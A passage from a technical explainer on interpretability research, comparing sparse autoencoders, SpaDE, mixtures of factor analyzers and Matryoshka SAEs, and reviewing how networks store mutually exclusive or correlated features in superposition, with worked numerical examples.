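| Two opposite latents for each of the 64 axes | 0 | about 0.28 | about 0.28 |

The last code is unrelated to the true features and turns on 64 latents for every input, but it is easy to compute. The first code has a lower loss, but a one-pass encoder probably can't produce it. The calculation doesn't prove that the diffuse code is optimal, because a better encoder than plain projection would narrow the gap. But it shows that a small penalty does little to favor a noisy sparse code over the diffuse one.

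The toy experiments that found absorption avoided this problem because their few features were at right angles and didn't interfere. Cui and colleagues reach a compatible result for SAEs without an L1 penalty. They prove that the true features are an optimal solution when no two directions have a positive cosine similarity and features are so rare that almost every input contains at most one, so the proof covers data in which the features already exclude one another.

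Bolik and colleagues report a more encouraging toy result, with up to 100 features in 50 dimensions, each on for 20% of inputs. When two features were on together, the latents were mostly a combination of those for each feature alone. But a diffuse dictionary might also pass this test, which doesn't check whether any latent matches a true feature and uses inputs with only one or two features, far fewer than the 20 in an average training input.

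The 200 fits therefore limit where the theory applies, but they don't refute it. Absorption and splitting are useful descriptions only if the latents roughly match features. The F1 of 0.81 shows that they do for first letters in Gemma, but in Plascencia's data they mostly don't, so there is little for nesting to distort. The experiment is also a poor test of nesting because the nested child features were 32 times rarer than the others, so the effects of nesting and rarity can't be separated.

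## When does competition find concepts that other methods miss?

Competition can help find concepts that exclude one another, because it changes the region of activation space in which a latent fires. Most of the distortions described so far arise when a method limits overlap between features that occur together.

Hindupur and colleagues derive these regions from a geometric view of the encoder. In this view, the encoder replaces its list of scores with the nearest list that satisfies a given rule, as in the definition of sparsemax. The table shows three such rules applied to the earlier example scores of 2, 1.8 and −1. ReLU, used in a standard L1 SAE, sets negative scores to zero.

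| Encoder | Rule for the code | Nearest code | Where a latent fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No negative values | 2, 1.8, 0 | On one side of a flat boundary |
| Top-1 | No negative values, at most one above zero | 2, 0, 0 | In a wedge with its tip at the origin |
| Sparsemax | No negative values, total of 1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | In a region bounded by its rivals |

Only the last two rules make latents compete. JumpReLU latents don't, so each one fires on a half-space, as ReLU latents do. *AbsTopK* (2025) gives a similar account, in which ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k each correspond to a different sparsity penalty.

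### Latents that fire in one place

SpaDE (short for "sparsemax distance encoder") is an SAE that Hindupur and colleagues designed around this idea. Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a learned point in activation space, and its score depends on how far the activation x is from that point:

scoreᵢ = −λ‖x − wᵢ‖²

A sparsemax turns the scores into a code. The model learns λ, and larger values make the code sparser. The loss includes a penalty, the sum of zᵢ‖x − wᵢ‖² over the latents, which pulls each prototype towards the activations it helps to represent.

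Suppose activations consist of a single number, there are prototypes at 1, 3 and 5, and λ is 0.5. At x = 3, the scores are −2, 0 and −2, so only the middle latent is on. At x = 2, they are −0.5, −0.5 and −4.5, so the first two latents share the total equally. The middle latent fires only between 1.5 and 4.5. A ReLU latent that fires at 3 must also fire at 1 or 5, because its region extends forever in one direction. A top-1 SAE without offsets would use the same latent for 1, 3 and 5, since they differ only in strength.

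The use of distances matters less than it seems. Expanding the square gives

−λ‖x − wᵢ‖² = −λ‖x‖² + 2λ x·wᵢ − λ‖wᵢ‖²

The first term is the same for every latent, and adding the same amount to all scores doesn't change sparsemax's output, so the term can be dropped. This leaves a linear score with an offset. With ReLU, these scores would make each latent active on a half-space, so the local regions come from the competition between latents.

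*From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares eight kinds of SAE on a network trained on the board game Othello and introduces a variant of SpaDE that scores prototypes by cosine similarity. This variant loses part of the advantage because it gives the same code to activations that point in the same direction but differ in length.

### Clusters inside a triangle

Hindupur and colleagues first tested SpaDE on six clusters of points in a plane, spaced 60 degrees apart. Three clusters are at distance 3 from the origin and three are at distance 1. They treated each cluster as a concept and trained four kinds of SAE, each with 128 latents.

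The outer clusters form a triangle with the inner ones inside it. A straight line can separate an outer cluster from the rest, but any half-plane that contains an inner cluster also contains at least one outer cluster. A latent that covers one inner and one outer cluster detects the inner one with a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is about 0.67, the highest a half-plane can achieve for an inner cluster. If the latent covers two outer clusters as well as the inner one, its F1 is 0.5.

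The trained ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1.0 on an outer cluster and at most 0.5 on an inner one. SpaDE sometimes split one cluster between groups of latents, but its best latents scored 1.0 on both. Top-k scored rather poorly on both.

That last result is a weak test of top-k because k ranged from 4 to 64, while the data have only two dimensions and one concept per point. With so many latents allowed, top-k achieved the lowest reconstruction error by using two of them as coordinate axes, which describe every point accurately but don't identify any cluster. A top-1 SAE with six latents could use a separate latent for each cluster, since the clusters all lie at different angles.

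### Concepts that need different numbers of latents

A concept can also vary along many dimensions. Describing where an activation lies within a flat cluster takes about one number per dimension of the cluster. Hindupur and colleagues built five such clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions and the same total variance.

Top-k explained at least 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. For the 6-dimensional cluster, k = 8 was enough. Setting k to the average dimension, about 48, would make it too large for three of the clusters and too small for the other two. ReLU, JumpReLU and SpaDE all used more latents for the larger clusters. At one setting, the number of latents SpaDE used almost matched each cluster's true dimension.

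This result is stronger evidence against a fixed k than for competition, because ReLU and JumpReLU adapted too. It also shows that a competitive code needn't have a fixed size, since sparsemax can leave one latent active or hundreds. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) adopts sparsemax for this reason. BatchTopK also lets the number of active latents vary between inputs, but Hindupur and colleagues didn't include it.

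Each SpaDE latent fired for only one cluster at every sparsity level shown, while some ReLU and JumpReLU latents fired for several clusters when their codes were dense.

### A small grammar and ten kinds of photo

The next two experiments used activations from neural networks. For the first, Hindupur and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial English-like grammar and used each token's part of speech as the concept. SpaDE's best latents reached an F1 of 1.0. The ReLU and JumpReLU scores were lower and peaked at a different sparsity for each part of speech, so no single setting was best for all of them. The comparison gave the other methods an advantage, because it used their best results from a range of settings but ran SpaDE only with the penalty that had worked on the toy clusters.

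For the second, they used the image network DINOv2 and photos from ten ImageNet classes, with about 1,500 images per class and 200 latents per SAE. SpaDE had the highest F1 for every class, and a perfect score for tench (a fish), English springers, French horns and gas pumps. Its latents also responded to parts of a picture, such as hands, fins and church windows.

However, an F1 computed for each class penalises latents that detect features shared between classes. A latent that detected hands perfectly would fire on people holding fish and on people playing horns, so it would score badly on both classes.

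All four experiments have this bias towards exclusive concepts, because each point belongs to one cluster, each token has one part of speech and each photo has one class. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only mutually exclusive concepts and that latents may co-occur differently when concepts overlap. They also warn that SpaDE's latents can become too specialised if the code is too sparse.

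A half-space may be the better shape for features that combine freely. If a network adds the same "red" direction to the activation for every red object, all the red activations lie on one side of a flat boundary, whatever the objects' shapes, and one ReLU latent can detect them all. A latent that fires only near the red circles would miss the red squares.

The fixed total doesn't itself rule out overlap. Hindupur and colleagues prove that any sparse code can be rewritten with a total of 1 by scaling the data down and adding a dictionary vector of zeros. For example, if one feature alone has a code of (1, 0) and two features together have (1, 1), the new codes could be (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), where the last latent makes up the rest of the total. They don't prove that SpaDE's encoder would learn such a code.

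### SpaDE on concepts that combine

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran a test closer to ordinary language. They generated about 382,000 sentences, each with a voice (active or passive), a tense (past or present), a sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and a domain (news, science, fantasy or other). The values within each concept are mutually exclusive, but the four concepts combine freely, so the 11 values produce 48 kinds of sentence.

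They trained SAEs on the middle layers of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each value, they found the latent whose activity correlated most strongly with it, then averaged these correlations. They also varied how often positive sentiment occurred with the science domain in the training data, to see when the SAEs started to confuse the two.

SpaDE lost its lead, and the best unsupervised methods were top-k SAEs and *sparse shift autoencoders*, which learn from the differences between pairs of activations. SpaDE's score stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 between the two values, then fell as the correlation increased. Linear probes trained on the labels did much better than any unsupervised method up to a correlation of 0.9.

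Since top-k also makes latents compete, the result is evidence against SpaDE's local regions more than against competition in general. It is also an imperfect test of those regions. On Pythia, about 41% of SpaDE's latents were on for a typical input, compared with 2.4% for top-k, so competition had hardly made the code sparse. On Gemma, the figures were about 3% and 0.6%. Mueller and colleagues also halved SpaDE's batch size on Gemma because it needed too much memory. One of them, Ekdeep Singh Lubana, also co-wrote the SpaDE paper, so the test is only partly independent.

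A second experiment increased the value of the best latent for one concept and measured the effect on all four. *Selectivity* is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on the other three. With nearly uncorrelated concepts, it averaged 0.84 for top-k and 0.29 for ReLU on Pythia, and 0.45 and 0.25 on Gemma. An average below 1 means that the side effects typically added up to more than the intended effect. The ReLU SAEs had 40 to 50% of their latents on, so top-k's higher selectivity could come from sparsity alone. The published scores don't include SpaDE.

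### A region and an offset

A different way to use competition is to make it choose a region and then describe the details separately. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a *mixture of factor analyzers*, which models an activation as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, and the columns of Wₖ are directions in which activations in that region tend to vary. The vector z gives the distance to move along each direction. As in any mixture model, the regions compete because their probabilities add up to 1, but the directions within a region can all be in use at once.

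In one region of Llama-3.1-8B, moving towards the centre makes the model more likely to produce words for film and book genres, such as "thriller" and "sitcom". Different directions within the region make words about fantasy, television or detective stories more likely. A narrower region covers the word "National", with directions for sports leagues and government bodies.

Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures on activations from two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each mixture had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, with ten directions per region. They set the initial centres by running k-means on 4 million activations. They then used gradient descent to adjust the centres, directions and noise together, maximising the probability of 100 million activations from general text.

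K-means, a plain one-hot code without the offset, had 1.3 to 1.5 times the mixture's squared reconstruction error with the same number of regions. The mixture's error was higher than that of public SAEs in eight of the 12 cases and lower in four, including all three cases at layer 8 of Llama. But the largest mixtures hold about 350,000 vectors, counting centres and directions, while the SAEs hold 65,000 and 131,000.

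### How interpretable is a two-part description?

Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations for each method, split each activation into the parts the method assigns it, and judged whether each part made sense in context. Weighted by length, interpretable parts made up an average of 0.96 of the mixture's description and 0.29 of the SAE's.

The gap is large, but the two methods were tested differently. The mixture has two parts to judge, a centre and an offset, whereas an SAE can have dozens or hundreds. For the offset, human judges checked whether the activation's nearest neighbours in the region shared a concept that the most distant points lacked. For the SAE, a language model checked whether existing descriptions of each latent fitted the text, so a latent could fail because its description was poor.

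The weighting may also favour the mixture. Activations in a network layer often share a large common component. In a mixture, every centre includes this component and is longer as a result. An SAE can store it in the decoder bias, which doesn't count as one of the SAE's parts. If a mixture's centre has length 10 and the offset within the region has length 2, an interpretable centre alone gives a score of 10/12, or about 0.83.

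A causal test does not need descriptions. Shafran and colleagues ran one using two tasks from a public benchmark. RAVEL tests whether a method can isolate facts about a place, such as its continent. MCQA tests whether it can isolate the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. For each task, they learned which parts of the method's description carry the relevant information and changed only those parts. The score is how often the model's answer then changed as it should.

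| Task | SAE | Mixture | PCA | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 70.0 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 56.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 53.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 64.9 | 80.2 | 77.9 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 57.0 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 54.0 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 65.6 | 70.5 | 74.3 | 91.7 |

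PCA (principal components analysis) has no regions or competition, and DAS is a supervised method that uses the task itself to search for the right directions. The mixture beat the SAE on every task. For this test, Shafran and colleagues trained small mixtures on the benchmark's own training data, with 25 or 50 regions for RAVEL and 100 or 250 for MCQA, which may explain part of the lead.

Two further tests on the same tasks separate the contributions of the regions and the offsets:

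| Version, on Gemma | RAVEL | MCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 86, 64, 60 | 80 |
| Centres only | 86, 64, 59 | 39 |
| One region for all activations | Same as the mixture | 35 |

On RAVEL, the choice of region is enough on its own, but so is a single set of directions with no regions. The mixture's lead over the SAE on these facts therefore can't be attributed to competition. On MCQA, the score falls sharply if either the choice of region or the offset is removed. A centre that represents a multiple-choice question can't also encode which answer is right unless the mixture has a separate region for each answer position. Otherwise, the offset has to carry that information.

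MCQA is the best evidence here that competing regions help, but PCA nearly matched the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama. The single-region version also had only as many directions as one region of the mixture, so it may have scored low because it had too few directions rather than because it had only one region.

### Steering towards a region

The mixture's advantage in steering was clearer. For each of 250 randomly chosen centres, Shafran and colleagues let a language model continue the phrase "I think that" while they moved its activation part of the way towards the centre:

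new x = (1 − α)x + αμₖ

For SAEs, they added a multiple of a latent's dictionary vector instead. A language model scored the results for fluency and for how well they matched the intended concept. The mixture roughly doubled the SAE's median score on Gemma and raised it by about a third on Llama, except at layer 8. Prompting and a supervised steering method scored higher than both. The mixture's text was usually a little less fluent, so the gain came from a stronger match to the concept.

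The formula also shows a drawback of treating regions as exclusive. At α = 0.5, it halves the original activation, including any features unrelated to the concept. "I think that" contains almost nothing worth keeping, so the loss doesn't lower the score on this test. In a conversation about a particular film, though, a user might want a more cheerful tone without changing the subject. Adding a centre to the activation would keep the original features, but when Shafran and colleagues tried this on one layer of Gemma, the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.12.

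### One theme, several regions

Nearby regions often share a theme, which suggests that regions don't each match a separate concept. Shafran and colleagues checked 670 regions from the mixtures with about 8,000 regions each, asking a language model whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. Regions became narrower as more were added, especially in Gemma, where many ended up representing a single word or pattern.

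These regions are exclusive in the method, but the network may represent them as one continuous shape. Bhalla and colleagues studied how SAEs handle such shapes, which they call *concept manifolds*. They built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, placed them in a 128-dimensional space, and created activations by adding up points from a few shapes at a time. They then trained top-k SAEs with 512 latents and found three outcomes:

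- In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents represents the whole shape, and their values change smoothly as the activation moves along it.
- In *shattering*, different latents represent different parts of the shape and rarely fire together.
- In *dilution*, many latents overlap and no small group represents the shape.

Capture was best with k near 4. A larger k led to dilution. A smaller k, which set a stricter limit, led to shattering, cutting continuous shapes into pieces even though several shapes were present at once.

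Bhalla and colleagues also trained five kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B, some with a top-k limit and some without. None captured the shapes compactly. On average, an SAE needed many more latents than a shape has dimensions, which suggests dilution. The researchers didn't test SpaDE or the mixture, and two of them also worked on SpaDE.

Local regions may not be the best way to represent concepts even when those concepts exclude one another in the data. A date names only one year, for example, yet most of the SAEs had latents that fired on all years with the same last digit, and others that fired on a whole decade. Covering a century this way takes 20 latents, ten for digits and ten for decades, while giving each year its own region takes 100. The overlapping code also represents the last digit that 1957 and 1967 share.

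Bhalla and colleagues used an *Ising model* to regroup the latents that belong to the same shape. The model estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or apart, after accounting for how often each fires and for the influence of the other latents. The estimate is positive for latents that capture a shape together and negative for latents that divide it between them, because each is off where the other is on. A strong estimate of either sign therefore suggests that two latents belong to the same shape.

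On Llama, this method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group for uncertainty in scientific measurements, which Bhalla and colleagues hadn't been looking for. The method worked much better than grouping latents by the similarity of their dictionary vectors, but they regard it as a workaround because a latent that responds to several shapes blurs the links between the groups.

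## How do networks themselves store features that exclude one another?

Every method described so far relies on an assumption about which features occur together, and whether that assumption is right depends partly on how the network arranges its features. When a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (superposition), two features that never occur together can share a dimension with almost no interference.

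### Two features in one dimension

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this with a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths f into a shorter activation x and then tries to recover the list:

x = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and b is a list of offsets. Each feature is absent from most inputs and has a random strength between 0 and 1 in the rest. Training reduces the squared difference between f̂ and f.

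Suppose a network has two features to store but only one dimension. It can store the first as +1 and the second as −1, so that x = f₁ − f₂. If only the first is present, with a strength of 0.8, then x is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, both correct. If the second is also present, the two partly cancel, as in Cui and colleagues' example, and both outputs are wrong. The effect of one feature on another's output is called *interference*. Here it does no harm when only one feature is present, because the ReLU sets the negative result to 0.

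The network could also store both features in the same direction, or store only one and always output the other's average value. The table gives the expected squared error of each option when each feature is present on 10% of inputs.

| How the features occur | Opposite directions | Same direction | One dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 0 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Independently | 0.003 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
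| Always together | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.031 |

Storing two features as opposite directions works perfectly if they exclude one another and nearly perfectly if they are rare and independent, but it is the worst option if they always occur together.

Elhage and colleagues note that without a ReLU, the best network keeps only the largest principal components and never stores more features than it has dimensions. ReLU networks with 400 independent features and 30 dimensions arranged the features in opposite pairs over a wide range of sparsity levels.

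### Correlated and anti-correlated features

Elhage and colleagues then made the features depend on one another. In a correlated set, all features are present or absent together, as fur, ears and eyes might be in photos of animals. In an anti-correlated set, at most one feature is present at a time. They used two-dimensional activations for most of these tests so they could plot every direction.

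Correlated features ended up at right angles if there was room, which prevents interference. With less room, they sat side by side. With even less, they merged into one direction that represented their sum. Anti-correlated features tended to share space, mostly by pointing in opposite directions.

One test had six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were rare, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair next to each other. As the features became more common, each pair gradually merged. In a larger network with two correlated sets, the directions within each set were nearly at right angles, even though the network as a whole was in superposition.

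If real networks also store mutually exclusive features as opposite vectors, low similarity between dictionary vectors isn't always a sign of a good dictionary. A correct dictionary with many opposite pairs would do badly on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test for the right L0, because the test ignores the sign of the similarity. However, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results apply to real networks.

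### When interference helps

Real words are correlated in more complicated ways than features in all-or-nothing sets. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on about 1.6 million passages of Wikipedia text, each 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs long. Each of the 10,000 features is the presence of a common word in a passage, so the true features are known.

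They scored each word by

R² = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance of the feature)

which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for a network that does no better than guessing the average. They also compared the output for a word in its real passage with the output when it was the only word present. If interference were always harmful, the word alone would give the better result.

For "Beatles", the opposite was true in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had R² values above 0.5 in context and close to zero on their own. "Christmas" on its own produced an output of 0.2 instead of 1, and words such as "December" supplied much of the rest.

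An example with made-up numbers shows how this can work without false alarms. Suppose "Christmas" adds 1 to its own output, related words add 0.8 between them, and the offset is −0.8:

| Words in the passage | Output for "Christmas" |
|---|---|
| "Christmas" alone | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| "Christmas" and related words | 1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 1 |
| Related words only | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |

The network gets the usual cases right but largely misses "Christmas" in an unusual context.

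This arrangement also needs smaller weights. Storing only the main patterns of co-occurrence requires a total squared weight equal to the number of dimensions, whereas giving each feature a direction of length 1 and filtering out the interference requires a total about equal to the number of features. *Weight decay*, a training penalty on large weights, therefore favours storing the co-occurrence patterns. In the experiments by Prieto and colleagues, words with related meanings formed clear clusters when the activation had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned with weight decay.

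These results are compatible with the earlier toy models, in which correlated features also moved close together when space was limited. They also show that this closeness can improve recovery. But a network can place a word among related words without representing it well, since words with an R² below 0.3 also formed meaningful clusters.

The names of the months formed a circle in the weights. January occurs with December and February more often than with August, and the two largest principal components of the data already form a circle. A long passage can mention several months, so a circle in the weights can come from features that overlap in the data.

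In a smaller test with 12 features and the same kind of circular correlations, the arrangement of features depended on how many dimensions the network had. With fewer than six, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it formed opposite pairs, and with 12, it gave each feature a direction at right angles to the rest. Since the data was the same each time, the angle between two features isn't a reliable sign of whether they exclude one another.

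Evidence from a large network is weaker. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 latents on the image network DINOv2. How often two latents fired together correlated only weakly (0.28) with how similar their dictionary vectors were, and Fel and colleagues note that methods of this kind may produce some positive correlation automatically. They also found nearly opposite vectors for pairs such as white and black shirts. Opposite vectors fit the toy models, but an SAE can also create them by splitting a single variable in two.

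### Categories as the corners of a simplex

Opposite directions can represent two alternatives, but categories usually have more than two. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a language model represents a set of alternatives as the corners of a *simplex*. For three alternatives the simplex is a triangle, and for four it is a tetrahedron. A simplex always has one dimension fewer than it has corners.

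Their theory concerns the last step of a language model, where every token in the vocabulary has a vector called its *unembedding*. The model scores each token by the dot product of this vector with the final activation, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A vector represents "bird" if adding it to the activation makes bird words more likely without changing anything unrelated, such as the odds of "owl" against "robin".

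Suppose the alternatives are mammal, bird and fish, and the model can give them any probabilities. Then it must be able to make fish more likely without changing the odds of mammal against bird. If the vectors for the three alternatives lay on one line, moving along it would always change those odds. So the vectors must form a triangle, and the model can move towards the fish corner at right angles to the side between mammal and bird. The same argument applies to any number of alternatives.

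Birds and mammals are both animals, and in the theory the "bird" vector is the "animal" vector plus a part at right angles to it. The corners for bird and mammal therefore share the "animal" component and should be fairly similar, unlike opposite features, which point away from each other. Park and colleagues suggest that this could make such features hard for an SAE to separate, and that "bird minus animal" would be a cleaner feature to look for.

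They tested the theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into a hierarchy. For Gemma, they used 593 noun and 364 verb categories. They first applied *whitening*, which rescales the space so that the token vectors vary equally in every direction. They then estimated a vector for each category from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the average for held-out members fell to about 0.

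They also added the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" to the activation. This raised the log-odds of animal words against plant words by 5.1 on average and lowered the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by only 0.06. But the change follows from the dot products, so it is the same for every text. Park and colleagues had also estimated these vectors from all the words in each category, with none held out.

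### Random words form simplices too

The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with nonsense categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". These categories also form simplices, and animal categories still form them when random numbers replace the model's trained token vectors.

This is expected from geometry. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on one line, and random points in Gemma-2B's 2,048-dimensional space almost never do. Two random vectors in that space are also typically nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Whitening pushes the token vectors further towards right angles.

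Park replied that the first version of the paper lacked baselines, and then described new ones. Replacing a category's parent with a random category moved the cosine similarity far from zero, which should not happen if right angles were only an effect of high dimension. Shuffled token vectors did give right angles at first, because every word in a child category is also in its parent and this overlap is enough to produce them. When the researchers drew separate 70% samples for parent and child, the similarity shifted to about −0.2 for shuffled vectors and stayed near zero for the real ones.

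These controls are good evidence that the right angles between parents and children reflect meaning. They don't test the simplex, so they can't restore its value as evidence. Park said the theory predicts both a simplex and that the words in each category should be concentrated at that category's corner. In practice, the words were somewhat spread out.

Even a perfect simplex wouldn't show that the features exclude one another. Overlapping features such as "red", "square" and "large" would also form a triangle if their vectors weren't on one line. The difference would appear in the activations, because only overlapping features can produce the sum of two corners, which lies outside the triangle.

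The right angles could also come simply from word statistics, as the circle of months does, without any special mechanism for categories. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, built word vectors from a single assumption, that words occur together less often the further apart they are in WordNet. Their vectors had nearly the same right angles between parents and children as Gemma's.

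The theory is also limited to the last layer, and the right angles disappear without whitening. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method can't handle names longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth".

### Sums of mixtures

Fel and colleagues propose the *Minkowski Representation Hypothesis*, in which alternatives compete within a group while several groups contribute to an activation at once. An activation for part of a rabbit photo might combine "rabbit" from a group of animals, "brown" from a group of colours and "fluffy" from a group of textures. Each group contributes a weighted average of a few landmark points, called *archetypes*, with weights that add up to 1, and the activation is the sum of these averages.

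The argument for this comes from how attention works:

1. An attention head scores the tokens it can read from, and a softmax turns the scores into weights.
2. The head's output is the average of the tokens' *value vectors* under these weights. It must therefore lie in the convex hull of those vectors.
3. The layer applies a linear map to each head's output and adds up the results.

The output of an attention layer is therefore always a sum of weighted averages, one per head. This proof covers a single layer's output, but the hypothesis claims more. It requires a fixed set of archetypes, while the value vectors in the proof come from the image and change with it. A network's activations also include the output of MLP blocks, which the proof doesn't cover.

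Fel and colleagues looked for signs of this structure in the last layer of DINOv2. A straight line between two activations soon left the region where real activations lie, but a path through nearest neighbours stayed close to it. Weighted averages of about ten archetypes per image reconstructed the activations as accurately as the SAE did. Archetypes that were used together formed distinct blocks, as they would if there were groups.

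They call this evidence preliminary and say other geometries could produce the same patterns. The reconstruction result is the least specific to their hypothesis. It tests only the single-group case, and the SAE had to use one dictionary for all images, while each image had its own small set of archetypes.

### Different features, same points

Fel and colleagues also prove that activations alone generally don't determine the groups. A regular hexagon with a point at its centre is a simple example, and at least three sets of features produce it:

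| Features in the network | Latents needed | Latents on at a corner | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choices with three options each | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Three choices with two options each | 6 | 3 | 2.6 |
| Six exclusive features | 6 | 1 | 1.73 |

In the first case, the options of one choice point towards 0°, 120° and 240°, and those of the other point towards 60°, 180° and 300°. In the second, each choice moves the activation forwards or backwards along one of three lines. In the third, each corner is a separate feature, and the centre means no feature is present. All three dictionaries reconstruct the seven points exactly. An L1 penalty favours the third, so an SAE could find six exclusive features even if the network represented two separate choices.

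A circle is ambiguous in a similar way. Seven exclusive on-off features, one for each weekday, fit into two dimensions if their directions are evenly spaced. In the toy network, each direction needs a squared length of 2.66 and an offset of −1.66. When Wednesday is on, its output is 2.66 − 1.66 = 1. Tuesday and Thursday get 2.66 × 0.62 − 1.66, which is about 0, and the ReLU removes the negative results for the other days. But a network could produce the same seven points by storing one variable, the position in the week, as a sine and a cosine. Seven one-hot latents and two signed coordinates both reconstruct these points perfectly.

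Moving an activation from one day towards the next also doesn't show whether the network stores the days as exclusive. The output probabilities should change smoothly either way, because a softmax moves gradually between options even when they are exclusive.

Prieto and colleagues call features *presence-coding* if they indicate that something is there and *value-coding* if they store a quantity. Presence-coding features can explain the geometry if it matches which features occur together, but if it appears without such correlations, the network has probably learned to store a value.

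They tested the second case with a network that learned the direction from one US city to another, such as north-west. The data contained no correlations between cities, but the network still arranged them as a map. A linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. Prieto and colleagues then removed parts of the city vectors:

| What remains of the city vectors | Accuracy |
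|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% |
| Only the coordinates | 93.2% |
| Everything except the coordinates | 22.4% |

The network therefore computes its answers mainly from the two coordinates, which reconstruction error could not have shown. The network was small and trained on one task, and Prieto and colleagues leave the harder problem of separating the two cases in real models to future work. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, because these contain information about the separate groups that the final sum no longer shows.

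## Can features compete inside a group and overlap across groups?

A sentence can mention Monday or Tuesday, be in English or French, and be about sport or politics. The options within each set mostly exclude one another, but any day can occur with any language and any topic. In a *grouped code*, latents likewise compete within each group, but the winners from different groups can be active together.

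With g groups of m options each, a grouped code describes m^g combinations using g × m latents. If the groups differ in size, the sizes multiply to give the combinations and add up to give the latents. For seven weekdays, ten languages and twenty topics:

| Code | Latents | Possible codes |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Any three latents on | 37 | 7,770 |
| One latent per group | 37 | 1,400 |

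The middle row is a top-k code with k = 3. It needs no more latents than the grouped code, but 82% of its possible codes make no sense here because they include, for example, two weekdays and no language. Most sentences don't mention a weekday, so a practical grouped code would also let a group stay empty, which gives 8 × 11 × 21 = 1,848 codes.

### Finding the rivals

A grouped method needs a rule for which latents compete with each other. In a concept bottleneck with a softmax for each group, people specify the groups. Grouped codebooks split the activation into equal pieces, regardless of what they contain. An SAE learns its latents from scratch, so it would have to learn the groups at the same time, and the number of possible groupings grows quickly. Six latents can form two groups of three in 10 ways, and twelve can form four groups of three in 15,400 ways.

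Co-activation is the obvious evidence on whether two features exclude each other, but it is weak when the features are rare. Two independent features that each occur on 0.5% of tokens occur together on one token in 40,000. At 0.05% each, they occur together on one in 4 million. Never seeing two such latents fire together is therefore little evidence that they are exclusive. An SAE can also create this pattern, since absorption and splitting turn nested features into latents that never fire together.

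Some grouping mistakes are more harmful than others. If two mutually exclusive features end up in different groups, the code can mark both as present, as a sigmoid layer can. If two features that do occur together end up in the same group, the code can't describe some inputs. For example, if a method groups red, green and circle together, and blue, square and triangle together, it can still describe a red square, but not a red circle, a green circle, a blue square or a blue triangle. For those four of the nine images, it must drop a property or learn a merged latent, as a one-hot code must.

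### General latents first

The best-known design for nested features doesn't learn groups. It tries to keep a general latent on when a more specific one fires. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. The loss adds up several reconstruction errors:

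loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖²

Here x̂₁ uses only the latents in the shortest *prefix* (for example, the first 100), x̂₂ uses a longer prefix that includes the shortest one, and x̂ₙ uses all the latents. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls.

The dog and labrador example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the shortest prefix contains only the dog latent. On a labrador, with the activation (1, 1), the prefix has a squared error of 1 if the dog latent fires and 2 if it doesn't. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for each labrador and reduces the L1 penalty by 0.59 units. It lowers the total loss only if the penalty is above about 1.7 per unit, whereas without the prefix any penalty above zero is enough. A penalty of 1.7 would shrink a lone latent of strength 1 to about 0.15.

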